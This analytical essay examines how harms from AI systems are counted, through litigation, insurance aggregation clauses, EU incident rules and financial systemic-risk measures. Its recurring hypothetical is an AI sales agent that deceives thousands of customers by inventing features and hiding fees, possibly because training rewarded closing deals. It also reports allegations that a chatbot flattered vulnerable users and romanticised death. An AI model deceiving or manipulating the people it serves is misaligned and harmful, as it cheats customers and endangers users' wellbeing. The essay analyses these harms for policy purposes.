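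Both effects are present in the sales agent case, because one model deceived 200,000 people in 200,000 conversations. Which matters more depends on whom the customers sue and for what. A customer who sues the firm that sold her the product has to show what the agent told her. If she sues the developer for releasing a model it knew was deceptive, much of her evidence will be the same as every other customer's. Wilf-Townsend calls this moving liability upstream and points out that legislators can make group lawsuits easier by doing it.

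Legislators can also ban a tool regardless of its results. In *Baker v. CVS*, a job applicant claims that the pharmacy chain's AI-scored video interview was in effect a lie detector test, which Massachusetts does not allow employers to require. If the applicant is right, everyone who took the interview has nearly the same claim, whatever score the AI gave them.

Wilf-Townsend's argument is partly a forecast, because litigation over AI is still new. But it suggests that how people count AI harms depends on which act they regard as the wrong. If a model deceives 200,000 customers, someone who regards its release as the wrong would count one, while someone who regards each deception as the wrong would count 200,000.

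### Harm that only a group can prove

Sometimes nobody can prove an individual injury, even though the harm to the group is clear. Wilf-Townsend imagines a brokerage chatbot that favours products on which the firm earns more. A neutral chatbot would have recommended them to 4,000 customers, but this one recommends them to 5,000. Because its answers vary partly at random, nobody can tell which 1,000 customers it steered wrongly.

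Each of the 5,000 customers therefore has a 20% chance of being one of the victims. In an ordinary civil case, a plaintiff has to show that her claim is more likely true than not. If these statistics are the only evidence, all 5,000 customers lose.

The table below assumes that each wrongly steered customer lost $6,000. It also includes a version in which the chatbot steered 4,500 people wrongly.

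| | 1,000 wrongly steered | 4,500 wrongly steered |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who got the recommendation | 5,000 | 8,500 |
| Chance that a given customer is a victim | 20% | 53% |
| Actual harm | $6 million | $27 million |
| Total awards if each customer sues and the court relies on the percentage | $0 | $51 million |
| Payment to each customer if all share the actual harm equally | $1,200 | About $3,200 |

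Judging each claim separately would make the firm pay too little in the first version and too much in the second. The legal scholar David Rosenberg proposed that in mass torts the defendant instead pay for the total harm and the group's members share the money in proportion. The firm would then pay the right amount. In the first version, however, 4,000 people who had lost nothing would each receive $1,200, and the real victims would get only a fifth of their losses.

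Courts have been reluctant to adopt this approach. *Artificially Intelligent Class Actions* argues that the Supreme Court has resisted statistical shortcuts because it demands accuracy about individual claims as well as the total, and that AI could help courts meet that demand. That may work when records show what happened to each person, but it would not help much with the brokerage chatbot. If chance partly determined who received which recommendation, it may be impossible to establish what a neutral chatbot would have told a particular customer.

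In other cases, no individual has a claim even in principle. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of a language model trained unlawfully on books by thousands of minor authors. Removing any one author's book would not affect the developer's profits, but removing all of them would make the model unsellable. No single author could show that the developer profited from her book, so the number of authors with valid claims to those profits would be zero.

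Incident databases have a similar problem. A database that recorded only harm to identified victims would omit the brokerage chatbot, even though a regulator with enough user reports might detect the pattern statistically.

### Claims that cost more than they are worth

A customer of the sales agent knows how much she lost, but suing may cost her more than that. Suppose she could recover $6,000, and an expert analysis of the model costs $300,000. If 50 such customers shared that cost, they would break even on it, and if all 200,000 did, each would pay $1.50. A class action can therefore make it worthwhile to bring claims that nobody would bring alone.

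She does have a cheaper option. In California, an individual can sue for up to $12,500 in small claims court without a lawyer, and a record of the chat might be enough to win against the firm that sold her the product. But if hundreds of customers did this in different counties, probably no one would notice that the cases involved the same model. Many firms also require customers to use private arbitration and give up the right to join a class action, and American courts generally enforce these terms. The number of lawsuits could therefore be a tiny fraction of the number of victims.

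A state attorney general could sue without waiting for the customers to do so. California's consumer protection laws allow penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sellers, the state's Supreme Court based the number of violations on the number of people the sellers had misled. If all the sales agent's victims were in California, the maximum penalty under that approach would be $500 million. Counting by person makes the sales agent case look far more serious than the single-event rule does.

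### The ChatGPT suits

By December 1, 2026, there were 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Most allege negligence, wrongful death and strict product liability, which means liability for a defective product without proof of carelessness.

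In November 2025, lawyers petitioned to coordinate eight suits, and on February 3, 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court granted coordination for 12. According to the *Case Update* from Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, these suits came from four counties and the court found that they share common questions of law and fact.

The petition stresses that the first eight cases all concerned the same version of ChatGPT, GPT-4o, and harm that arose in or after April 2025. It also stresses that the plaintiffs blamed the same design choices, including the chatbot's memory of intimate details and its tendency to flatter users and affirm their emotions.

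The eight cases also differed in clear ways. Five were about deaths, and two of the people who died were minors. The other three were brought by adults who said the chatbot had caused delusions and, in two cases, suicidal thoughts. The petition treats these differences as minor, but the people who filed it had an interest in doing so. They also expected to question at least 25 lay witnesses, as well as 20 company employees and 15 experts, so much of the evidence would probably concern individual lives.

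OpenAI supported coordination. Adam Raine's parents, who had filed the first suit in August 2025, opposed it, as did First County Bank, which was suing for the estate of a woman killed by her son. Delay was likely one reason, since the order paused all the cases until a coordinating judge took over. This would most hurt plaintiffs whose cases were already well advanced.

OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, to which product liability law would not apply, while the families say its design choices are product defects. The outcome of this dispute would probably affect nearly all the coordinated suits, but even if the families win it, each will still have to prove specific causation.

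The case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, shows how personal that evidence can be. According to the San Francisco Focal report, his family alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and romanticised death. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco*, his father says that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. Other plaintiffs are unlikely to have conversations like these. His last conversations also came about a year after the harms in the first suits began, and if they involved a later model, his case has less in common with the others.

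Tech Justice Law (2026) announced the Habib suit in October, along with two others. In the same week, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Bernard and Hendrix reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states filed separately, although they shared lawyers and their complaints contained long identical passages. Private plaintiffs also filed a proposed class action over the collection of children's information. A class is easier to justify there because a company may collect every child's information in much the same way, even if its chatbot tells each child something different.

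### The social media suits

The litigation over social media is further along. Young people and their families have sued Meta, YouTube and other companies over features they say are addictive. California coordinated its state cases in Los Angeles, while the federal cases form a multidistrict litigation in a Northern California court. The law firm Crowell & Moring lists the federal litigation among the cases to watch in 2026.

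In October 2023, Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles County Superior Court ruled that the platforms were not products for the purposes of product liability. She allowed the plaintiffs' negligence claims to proceed, along with a claim that Meta had fraudulently concealed risks. Her ruling does not bind Schulman in the ChatGPT cases, but OpenAI can cite it to support its argument that a chatbot is a service. The plaintiffs in those cases can reply that Kuhl still allowed the negligence claims.

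In March 2026, a California jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. Other juries do not have to follow the verdict, so it is not a precedent in the strict sense, though SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* calls it a significant one for thousands of similar suits pending in the state. Other plaintiffs can use much of the same evidence about how the companies designed their platforms, but they will have to prove their own injuries. The verdict probably matters most for settlement talks.

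State attorneys general settled with Meta in August 2026, which Bernard and Hendrix suggest may have encouraged them to sue OpenAI. School districts have had less success in California's courts. Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits* reports that an appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims over children's mental health brought by four districts, from California, Florida, Washington and Rhode Island. A school district may bear costs from many mild cases that no family would take to court, but under this ruling it could not recover those costs through these claims.

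## Counting by common cause: insurance clauses and financial incident rules

An insurer may have to treat many claims as one loss, even when each injured person brings a separate claim. Whether it must depends mostly on the wording of the policy. Judges in several countries have decided disputes over such wording for decades, and their decisions contain some of the most careful reasoning on when many harms share one cause. A related EU rule requires banks and other financial firms to add up small technology failures that have the same root cause.

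### What the count is worth to each side

At one of the 400 firms that used the sales agent, the agent cheated 500 customers out of $6,000 each, and they all claim their money back from the firm. Suppose the firm's liability policy covers the agent's false statements. Under that policy, the firm pays the first $25,000 of each occurrence (the retention), and the insurer pays the rest, up to a limit of $10 million per occurrence.

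If each claim is a separate occurrence, the insurer pays nothing, because each $6,000 claim is less than the retention. The firm bears the full $3 million. If the 500 claims are one occurrence, the firm pays the $25,000 retention once and the insurer pays the other $2.975 million.

With larger claims and a lower limit, the two sides would swap positions. Suppose the agent had cheated 30 business customers out of $100,000 each, still $3 million in total, and the policy's limit was only $1 million. If the claims counted separately, the insurer would pay $75,000 on each, or $2.25 million. If they counted as one, it would pay only the $1 million limit.

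| | 500 claims of $6,000, limit $10 million | 30 claims of $100,000, limit $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Total claimed | $3 million | $3 million |
| Insurer pays if claims count separately | $0 | $2.25 million |
| Insurer pays if claims count as one | $2.975 million | $1 million |
| Count the firm prefers | One | Separate |

An insurer and its customer agree on an aggregation clause before any claims are made, so neither can be sure which way of counting them it will prefer. English judges therefore try to read these clauses neutrally. In the UK Supreme Court's *AIG Europe Limited v Woodman and others* (2017), Lord Toulson explained that a clause may help the insurer in one case by capping what it pays, and the customer in another by capping the deductible.

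With a severity threshold, by contrast, grouping harms can lift a case above the threshold but can't bring it below, so a developer will always want harms counted separately. If a legislator copied an insurance clause into an AI law that carries penalties, judges might well read it more narrowly than they would in an insurance policy.

### Event wording

Some insurance clauses group losses that arise from one event or one "occurrence", terms that usually mean the same thing. Others group losses that have one cause. The English judge Mr Justice Morison, quoted in Carter Newell's *Contractor self-insured retentions and the impact of aggregation*, explained that an event is what happened, while a cause is why it happened.

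English courts decide whether several losses make up one event by looking for unity of time, place, cause and human intention. In 1996, Mr Justice Rix applied this test to the loss of 15 Kuwait Airways aircraft, which Iraqi forces had seized at Kuwait's airport during the 1990 invasion, and counted one occurrence. The Australian law firm Colin Biggers & Paisley quotes his advice to judge the matter as an informed observer in the insured party's position would.

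The 500 deceptive sales at one firm have a common cause, but they took place over five months in 500 separate conversations. Intention is harder to assess because no person planned the deceit. A court applying this test would probably find 500 events.

An Australian case supports that view. A plumber negligently installed waterproof membranes in the bathrooms of 47 houses under a single subcontract, and his policy had a $300 deductible for each claim. He had to pay the deductible 47 times, a total of $14,100, because the court did not accept that his negligence was itself an event. In an English case that Colin Biggers & Paisley also describes, a ship broke down three times and the court found one occurrence, because each breakdown had led to the next. The agent's sales are more like the bathrooms, because they went wrong for the same reason but none caused another.

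Even a failure that leads to a series of bad decisions may not count as an event. In the early 1980s, an underwriter called Outhwaite took on 32 contracts that exposed his investors to asbestos claims, without researching the danger. According to the House of Lords' *Axa Reinsurance (UK) Plc v Field*, arbitrators treated this failure as one event and a High Court judge agreed. But in 1995 the Court of Appeal counted 32 events, according to Mondaq's *Aggregation of losses*. By the same reasoning, if a developer supplied an untested model to 400 firms, its failure to test the model would probably not count as a single event.

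### Cause wording

Clauses that refer to "one source or original cause" usually group many more claims. Colin Biggers & Paisley explains that people who choose this wording deliberately allow the widest possible search for something that unites the losses. Courts have accepted an employer's failure to train its sales staff and the negligent manufacture of a product as originating causes.

The firm's 500 claims would very likely count as one under such a clause, because they all result from the model's tendency to deceive customers. On the same facts, the firm would then recover $2.975 million instead of nothing.

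### The World Trade Center

In July 2001, Silverstein Properties arranged insurance for the World Trade Center with about two dozen insurers, with a combined limit of about $3.5 billion per occurrence. When hijackers flew two aircraft into the towers that September, the loss far exceeded the limit. Silverstein could recover up to $3.5 billion if the attacks counted as one occurrence, and up to $7 billion if they counted as two.

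Almost none of the insurers had issued a final policy by the day of the attacks, so the courts had to determine which draft wording each one had accepted. Silverstein's broker had circulated a form that defined an occurrence as all losses attributable "to one cause or to one series of similar causes", regardless of the time or area involved. In *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company* (2003), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit held that three insurers had accepted this form and that the attacks were one occurrence under it. Silverstein's side had already conceded that this was the most reasonable reading of the definition, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York in *SR International Business Insurance Co. Ltd. v. World Trade Center Properties LLC*.

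Another insurer, Travelers, had used its own form, which did not define "occurrence". Silverstein asked the courts to rule, without a trial, that the attacks had to be two occurrences under that form, but they refused. In December 2004, a jury found two occurrences in a trial involving a group of the insurers. Pasich (2005), in *An Analysis of the World Trade Center 'Two Occurrences' Decision*, wrote that the verdict was worth up to $1.1 billion to Silverstein.

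The difference depended partly on when the attacks happened. The district court noted evidence that, without them, all the insurers would eventually have agreed to policies that left "occurrence" undefined. A jury might then have decided the number of occurrences for all of them. California's AI statute also leaves "incident" undefined, so the outcome of a dispute over two linked AI failures could be just as hard to predict.

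### Lloyds TSB and 22,000 pensions

The pension claims against companies in the Lloyds TSB banking group closely parallel the sales agent case. The companies sold private pensions to people who already had pensions through their jobs, and often failed to give them the "best advice" that the rules required. About 22,000 customers claimed a total of about £125 million, an average of about £5,700 each, and no claim exceeded £35,000.

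The companies' insurance had a deductible of £1 million per claim. The insurer owed nothing if the claims counted separately, but if they counted as one, the companies would pay £1 million themselves and could recover up to £124 million, subject to the policy's limit.

Under the policy, claims counted as one if they resulted from a "single act or omission (or related series of acts or omissions)". The companies argued that all the claims resulted from their failure to train their sales staff properly. CMS's *House of Lords overturn Court of Appeal decision on aggregation* describes how three courts ruled on this argument. The trial judge agreed that the failure to train was a single omission. The Court of Appeal thought the legal cause was the bad advice, but still grouped the claims because the failures were similar and had a common origin.

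In 2003, the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled unanimously for the insurer. The policy covered liability for breaking the sales rules, and staff committed a separate breach each time they failed to give a customer the best advice. One of the judges, Lord Nicholls, admitted that the lower courts' conclusion was attractive.

The judges left open one point that matters for AI. As the UK Supreme Court later explained, Lord Hoffmann would have grouped acts only if together they had caused each claim. Lord Hobhouse would also have grouped claims from customers who had all received the same misleading document. If the sales agent gave every customer the same false description, it would resemble that document, but if it made up a different description for each customer, even Lord Hobhouse's approach might not group the claims.

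The policy's wording probably decided the case. In another English dispute, *Countrywide Assured Group v Marshall*, the insured company had also failed to train people who then mis-sold financial products. Its policy referred to an originating cause, and the court accepted the lack of training as one.

### Distillers and thalidomide

An insurance policy can also group claims without treating them as a single event. The drug company Distillers faced claims from families in Australia whose children were born with severe deformities after their mothers took thalidomide during pregnancy. Its insurance policy had a limit of £50,000 for all claims from a "series" of occurrences traceable to one source.

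According to Colin Biggers & Paisley, the High Court of Australia decided in 1974 that each mother's use of the drug was a separate occurrence, but that the occurrences formed a series because they were similar enough and followed one another in time. The insurer therefore owed at most £50,000 for all of them. Grouping the claims left Distillers to pay almost everything itself, whereas in the Lloyds TSB case it would have saved the insured companies a large sum.

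The Distillers clause may be a better model for an AI law than a rule that treats all harm from one cause as one incident. A regulator could record each firm's use of the sales agent as a separate incident, then add up the losses because the incidents were similar and came from one source. The records would still show who was hurt and where. California's July 2025 draft would have done something similar with the phrase "scheme, or course of conduct".

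### Spire Healthcare and one surgeon

Ian Paterson, a breast surgeon, harmed hundreds of patients over 14 years at two private hospitals owned by Spire Healthcare. Some patients needed a full mastectomy, but he left breast tissue behind, so their cancer was more likely to return. He falsely told others that they had cancer or a pre-cancerous condition, then performed operations they did not need. About 750 former patients sued. Spire spent a little over £37 million on the litigation, including about £27 million for a compensation fund (MacKenzie, 2022, *Spire Healthcare Ltd v Royal and Sun Alliance Insurance Ltd*).

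Spire's policy covered up to £10 million for all claims "consequent on or attributable to one source or original cause", and up to £20 million in total. The trial judge found two causes, because the two groups of patients had been wronged in different ways. Kennedys' *Spire v RSA* reports that he also saw different motives. Paterson seems to have performed the unnecessary operations largely for money, but there was no evidence that he gained financially from the incomplete ones. On this view, the insurer owed £20 million.

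The Court of Appeal disagreed in January 2022 and halved that amount. It said the judge should have looked for a factor that unified the claims instead of focusing on their differences. Paterson himself was such a factor, as were his dishonesty, his practice of operating without informed consent and his disregard for his patients' welfare.

The judges gave the example of an incompetent orthopaedic surgeon who misses one patient's fracture, botches another's operation and gives a third the wrong aftercare instructions. The hospital would be liable to all three patients for the same reason: it engaged the surgeon or failed to supervise him properly.

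### From one surgeon to one model

If an English court treated a model like Paterson, it could group harms that look different. Suppose the sales agent invented product features for some of a firm's customers, hid fees from others and made up reviews for the rest. Under a clause like Spire's, these harms could all have one original cause.

MacKenzie contrasts the decision with an older case, *Cox v Bankside*, in which the court accepted that several people who made the same mistake could each be a separate cause. Together, the cases suggest that who made the mistakes matters more than how similar the mistakes were. Two models from rival developers could mislead customers in identical ways and count as two causes, while one model that misled them in three different ways could count as one.

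Spire is only a rough guide to AI. The judges declined to set a general rule even for one person's conduct, as Reed Smith's *The search for an "originating cause"* points out, so later courts have to look at the facts of each case. It is also unclear whether the surgeon corresponds to the underlying model, one version of it, or the agent as a particular firm set it up. If the developer retrained the model in the third month and the deceit continued, a court would have to decide whether the new version was a new cause.

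If a surgeon's general incompetence can link unrelated errors, as in the orthopaedic example, perhaps a model's general unreliability can too. A court might then group false product descriptions with wrong delivery dates caused by an out-of-date calendar. That seems to go too far, because someone could fix the calendar without stopping the false descriptions.

Spire was also a single company claiming under its own insurance, so the court did not have to decide whether claims against other hospital companies had the same cause. The sales agent's 400 firms would normally each have their own policy, and an aggregation clause in one policy does not group claims under another. Only the developer's own insurer, or a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), would probably have to consider whether the claims of all 200,000 customers had the same cause.

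### The EU's rule for recurring incidents

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to report "major" technology incidents to regulators. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets the criteria for a major incident and includes a rule for recurring failures.

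Under Article 8(2), several incidents that are not major individually count as one major incident if they meet three conditions:

- At least two of them happened within six months.
- They have the same apparent root cause.
- Together they meet the normal test for a major incident.

Firms must check for recurring incidents every month, although microenterprises and certain other firms are exempt.

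To be major under the normal test, an incident must affect critical services and either involve a malicious intrusion that may lead to data losses or cross at least two other thresholds. An incident crosses one threshold if it affects more than 100,000 clients or more than 10% of those who use the service, and another if it costs more than €100,000. Other thresholds cover matters such as duration, effects in several countries and damage to reputation.

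Suppose a bank's fraud-detection model wrongly freezes card payments three times between January and April. Each failure affects a different 40,000 of the bank's one million card customers and costs the bank €45,000. Each is below the thresholds for customers and cost, so if it crosses no others, it is not a major incident on its own. Together, the failures affect 120,000 customers and cost €135,000, which exceeds both thresholds. If the same fault in the model apparently caused all three, the bank must report them as one major incident. The European Commission's *Article 3 Recurring ICT-related incidents* (2025) requires the bank to provide the information in aggregated form.

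The Commission's stated reason is that repeated failures with a similar apparent root cause can point to serious weaknesses in how a firm manages incidents and risks. This would also be a good reason to add up small AI failures, even if their total harm was modest.

A similar rule covers cloud providers, online marketplaces and some other digital businesses. The European Commission's *Article 4 Recurring incidents* (2024) uses the same six-month period and also requires the incidents to share an apparent root cause. But the incidents count together only if they meet the rule's test for financial loss to the business itself. A series of small failures that injured customers without costing the business much would not qualify.

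DORA shows that regulators can write a common-cause rule with a clear procedure. The monthly check partly addresses the complaint from California's trade groups that a developer may not have the facts in time. The word "apparent" also helps because it lets a bank group incidents before finishing its investigation. But a bank could describe each root cause very narrowly to avoid a report, and a fault that reappeared every seven months would never meet the first condition.

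As it stands, the rule would not solve the sales agent problem. DORA applies to financial firms, and each firm adds up only its own incidents. If 400 banks had used the agent, none would have had to count the other banks' losses. The agent's deception probably would not qualify as a technology incident either, because DORA's definition requires that the security of the firm's systems be compromised. The monthly check would also be harder for a developer than it is for a bank, because the records of most sales would belong to the developer's customers.

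### Why a common cause matters for catastrophes

A common cause can make possible a disaster that would otherwise be almost impossible. Suppose that each of 400 firms has a 1% chance per year of a fraud that costs its customers $3 million. On average, four firms a year would have one, at a total cost of $12 million. If the frauds were independent, the chance of 16 or more firms having one in the same year would be less than one in 100,000. Losses would pass $1 billion only if at least 334 firms had one that year.

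Now suppose that all 400 firms use the same model, and that it has a 1% chance per year of developing a fault that leads to fraud at every firm. The average cost is still $12 million a year, but there is now a 1% chance each year of losing $1.2 billion. An assessor who looked at each firm separately would see the same risk in both cases. Judging whether a catastrophe is likely requires asking which harms could come from the same source.

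Counting by cause also gives an assessor something to examine before release. Nobody can predict which firms will buy the model or which of their customers it will cheat, but testers can check whether it makes false claims when under pressure to sell. If it does, the developer can estimate the harm across all the firms likely to use it.

### How remote can the cause be?

Counting by cause can group too much, because nearly everything has a common cause if one goes back far enough. The sales agent's deceit and the chatbot's careless drug advice both depended on the invention of language models. An assessor who accepted that as a cause could group almost every harm from AI and call the total catastrophic. In the Woodman case, Lord Toulson warned that if insurers could group all claims from similar negligent acts in different settings, the scope for aggregation would be "almost limitless".

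Judges have limited this in several ways. Under "original cause" wording, the cause need not be the only or most immediate one, but it must have some causal link to the loss. According to Kennedys, the Court of Appeal in Spire also ruled out remote or coincidental causes that don't meaningfully explain what happened. The agent's readiness to invent product features explains why it cheated these customers when other AI systems treated theirs honestly. The invention of language models doesn't explain that difference, so it fails the test.

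Narrower wording can set a stricter limit on grouping. In Woodman, 214 investors in holiday developments in Turkey and Morocco said the same solicitors had released their money to the developers without adequate security. The solicitors' insurance paid up to £3 million per claim, and the claims came to more than £10 million. The policy grouped similar acts or omissions "in a series of related matters or transactions".

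The Supreme Court found that the claims of investors in the same development were related, because the investors were financing one project and were protected by one trust. It saw no basis on the known facts for combining the Turkish claims with the Moroccan ones, because the two projects, though strikingly similar, involved different sites and separate trusts. A court applying the same wording to the sales agent might group the claims at each firm, if it grouped them at all, but not across all 400.

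These limits exclude the most far-fetched groupings but leave room for argument over less remote causes. Suppose investigators find that the agent invents features and hides fees, and they record two faults. If they later discover that both habits came from training that rewarded the model for closing deals, they might record only one. If invented features caused $700 million in losses and hidden fees caused $500 million, the combined $1.2 billion would then exceed California's threshold if incidents were counted by cause. A developer would therefore have a reason not to investigate too deeply.

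Establishing that losses share a cause can also take a lot of work. In the High Court of Justice's *WRBC Corporate Member Limited v AXA XL Syndicate Limited & Ors* (2026), an insurer wanted to recover 174 losses from its reinsurers, mostly from conferences and other gatherings cancelled during the Covid pandemic. It put the losses into seven groups, one for each place whose government had restricted gatherings, and claimed about $177 million. The reinsurers wanted to apply the $1 million deductible to each loss, which would have reduced the claim to about $40 million.

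Mr Justice Waksman explained that even if the insurer was right about the wording, he would still have to decide what had caused each of the 174 losses. The reinsurers argued that some organisers had cancelled because of a different government measure, or for another reason. An investigator looking into the sales agent would face the same task with 200,000 sales, some of which probably went wrong because of a firm's own instructions. In practice, she would have to examine a sample.

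### Repeated AI errors: one claim or many?

In September 2025, the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the businesses that run the Lloyd's insurance market in London, warned that if an AI tool repeatedly caused an error, it could be difficult to decide whether an aggregation clause should apply. The warning appeared in *The impact of artificial intelligence on the international E&O market*, which discusses errors and omissions insurance. This insurance covers professionals such as lawyers and accountants against claims over their mistakes.

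Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, of the law firm Slaughter and May, spell out the consequence. The losses could count as one claim with a single limit and deductible, or as several separate claims. They expect insurers to model the risk that one flaw in a widely used AI platform leads to many claims at once, and to strengthen their aggregation clauses in response. (Some insurers have avoided the question by excluding AI claims altogether.)

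Stronger aggregation clauses protect insurers when claims are large, but they can increase payouts when an AI system makes many small mistakes. Suppose one insurer covered all 400 of the sales agent's firms, with the $25,000 retention and $10 million limit described earlier. If every customer's claim counted separately, each would fall below the retention and the insurer would pay nothing. If each firm's claims counted as one, it would pay $2.975 million to each firm, or $1.19 billion in total. Insurers use the term "accumulation risk" for the danger that one cause will produce losses under many policies at once.

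There is little evidence yet on how often this happens. The Lloyd's Market Association relied on its members' opinions in a 2025 survey because hardly any data on AI claims existed. The most concerning of the four scenarios it analysed was AI giving clients bad professional advice, and 58% of respondents thought the losses might reach the full policy limit. But no scenario drew more than 19 responses, so that percentage is unreliable.

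The association also suggested that relying on AI may be like relying on junior staff, except perhaps in scale. That comparison could support either grouping claims or counting them separately. Lloyds TSB's sales staff gave bad advice thousands of times, and the House of Lords did not group the claims. But the bad advice came from many people, whereas a firm's AI tool may be closer to a single employee who serves every client, which would make it more like Paterson.

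No court appears to have ruled on whether repeated errors by one AI tool count as one claim or many. When one does, it will probably start with the policy's wording, as the courts did in the World Trade Center and Lloyds TSB cases. Insurers and their customers could reduce the uncertainty by agreeing in advance whether a "cause" means a model, a version of it or a particular fault.

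## Measuring total harm across a population

Counting by common cause still starts with separate losses and groups them. That doesn't work well for diffuse harm, such as a chatbot making millions of users slightly more suspicious of their relatives. An assessor could instead measure the harm across everyone who used the chatbot, much as public health agencies do with air pollution.

The result can be a total, a rate or an exposure. In the sales agent case, the total is $1.2 billion in losses and the rate is 800 cheated customers per million each month. The exposure is the 50 million people who bought from a firm that used the agent, whether or not it cheated them. Exposure is the least direct measure of harm, but an assessor can estimate it before anyone is harmed.

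Dividing the same customers among more firms wouldn't change any of these figures. Averages can mislead, however, because 249 of every 250 customers lost nothing.

### SRISK: a bank's shortfall in a crisis

Economists developed several measures of this kind for banks during and after the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. A bank's capital shortfall does more damage when other banks are weak too. A stronger bank can usually buy one that fails in good times, but when many banks run short of capital together, there may be no buyer, and they all cut back on lending.

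SRISK is an estimate of that shortfall. The economists Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, define it as the amount of capital a firm can expect to lack if the stock market falls severely:

SRISK = k × debt − (1 − k) × equity × (1 − LRMES)

Equity is the market value of the firm's shares, and k is the fraction of its assets it must hold as equity, here 8%. LRMES, or long-run marginal expected shortfall, is the fraction of its share value the firm can expect to lose in the crisis.

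A bank with $90 billion of debt and shares worth $10 billion needs $8 billion of equity against its $100 billion of assets, so it has $2 billion to spare. If its shares lost 40% in a crisis, its equity would fall to $6 billion and its assets to $96 billion. It would then need $7.68 billion of equity, leaving a shortfall of $1.68 billion. The formula gives the same answer: 0.08 × 90 − 0.92 × 10 × 0.6 = 1.68.

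Estimating LRMES is the hard part. Brownlees and Engle use past share prices to simulate many possible months, keep those in which the market falls by more than 10%, and average the firm's losses in them. New York University's V-Lab, which publishes weekly estimates for large financial firms, uses a simpler formula and assumes a much worse crisis. According to V-Lab's *Global Dynamic MES*, the default is a 40% market fall over six months. In that crisis, a bank whose shares tend to move in line with the market would lose 40% of its value. If its shares tend to move one and a half times as much as the market, it would lose about 54%, and the SRISK of the example bank would rise to $2.9 billion.

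Brownlees and Engle measure the risk to the whole system by adding up the shortfalls of all the firms. They count a firm with capital to spare as zero, because in a crisis its surplus is unlikely to reach the firms that need it. The sum is roughly what a government would have to pay to rescue the system.

Among large American firms, SRISK ranked Lehman Brothers, Bear Stearns, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as top contributors to systemic risk as early as the first quarter of 2005, more than three years before Lehman collapsed. Firms' SRISK before the crisis also helped to predict which of them would need capital from the Federal Reserve during it. These tests were retrospective, though, and a good warning sign is easier to design when the outcome is already known.

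### "Systemic as part of a herd"

SRISK assumes a crisis and estimates its effect on one firm. Another measure, CoVaR, assumes that one firm is in distress and estimates the value at risk of the whole financial system. Value at risk is the loss that a firm or system should exceed only rarely, such as in one week out of 100.

Suppose the system's value at risk is 5% of its value in weeks when a bank does about as well as usual, and 12% in weeks when it is in distress. The difference of seven percentage points, written ΔCoVaR, is the extra risk associated with the bank's distress.

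Adrian and Brunnermeier (2011) point out in *CoVaR* that firms too small to matter alone can be "systemic as part of a herd". If 100 institutions act identically, they can be as dangerous as one large institution. During the American savings and loan crisis of the late 1980s, savings institutions threatened the financial system as a group, though no single one did.

Both measures capture this. If the bank in the example split into 100 identical banks, each would have an SRISK of only $16.8 million, but the total would still be $1.68 billion. In a longer paper, also called *CoVaR*, Adrian and Brunnermeier show that each of the smaller banks would have the same ΔCoVaR, in percentage terms, as the original. A supervisor could therefore tell from examining just one of them that it belonged to a group that was dangerous as a whole.

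Under the single-event rule, by contrast, splitting the same losses among more firms can bring each incident below the threshold. An assessor who followed the herd argument would start from the fact that all 400 firms depend on the same model and treat a small firm's use of it as part of a large risk.

ΔCoVaR doesn't show that one bank's distress causes the system's losses. Both might result from a fall in house prices, for example. Adrian and Brunnermeier consider ΔCoVaR a useful analytical tool but advise regulators not to make it an explicit target or use it to set taxes on systemic risk.

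"CoVaR" also warns that risk tends to build up in calm periods, when measures based on current prices look reassuring. The paper therefore constructs a forward-looking version of ΔCoVaR from features such as a firm's size and borrowing. Its value at the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR that appeared during the 2007–2009 financial crisis. AI risk may also build up while few incidents are reported, so a low rate of reported incidents is weak evidence about what would happen if a model used by thousands of firms went wrong.

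### Where the analogy with AI breaks

V-Lab can estimate a bank's SRISK without the bank's help, because listed companies publish their balance sheets and investors price their shares every trading day. Nobody keeps comparable records of the harm from AI. The losses caused by the sales agent would appear, if anywhere, in the bank statements of 200,000 people.

Finance also has a common unit. An economist can add a $2 billion shortfall at one bank to a $3 billion shortfall at another, but someone assessing AI harms has no obvious way to add a false belief to a lost friendship or a death. The assessor could weight each kind of harm, but the total would then depend heavily on the weights.

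Estimating the effects of a crisis would also be harder for AI. Economists can estimate LRMES from decades of share prices, including several crashes. The equivalent for AI might be the fraction of a model's users whom a serious fault would harm. There is little history from which to estimate that fraction, although tests before release could help.

Even in finance, the results depend on choices on which reasonable people differ. V-Lab sets k at 5.5% for European firms because they follow different accounting standards. With that value, the example bank would have a surplus of $720 million instead of a shortfall of $1.68 billion. A note published by the Federal Reserve (2020) argues that SRISK is generally too low because of how it defines a shortfall, and proposes an alternative.

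Measuring exposure is probably the part of the method that transfers best to AI. A developer could estimate how many people use products built on its model, in which industries, and how quickly the firms selling those products could switch to another model. An assessor could then choose a plausible fault and estimate the total harm it would cause, without deciding how many incidents that harm would count as.

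### Standing conditions and tolerances

Exposure concerns harm that might happen, whereas in a standing condition, harm is already happening across a population but has no clear start, end or single event. Gomez and colleagues' examples are psychological harm from chatbots and the gradual erosion of reliable information.

Their criteria for international escalation dealt badly with continuous, worldwide harms, because such harms always meet a test for cross-border spread. A regulator who escalates whenever the test is met would be escalating constantly, while one who disregards it would have no signal for when to escalate.

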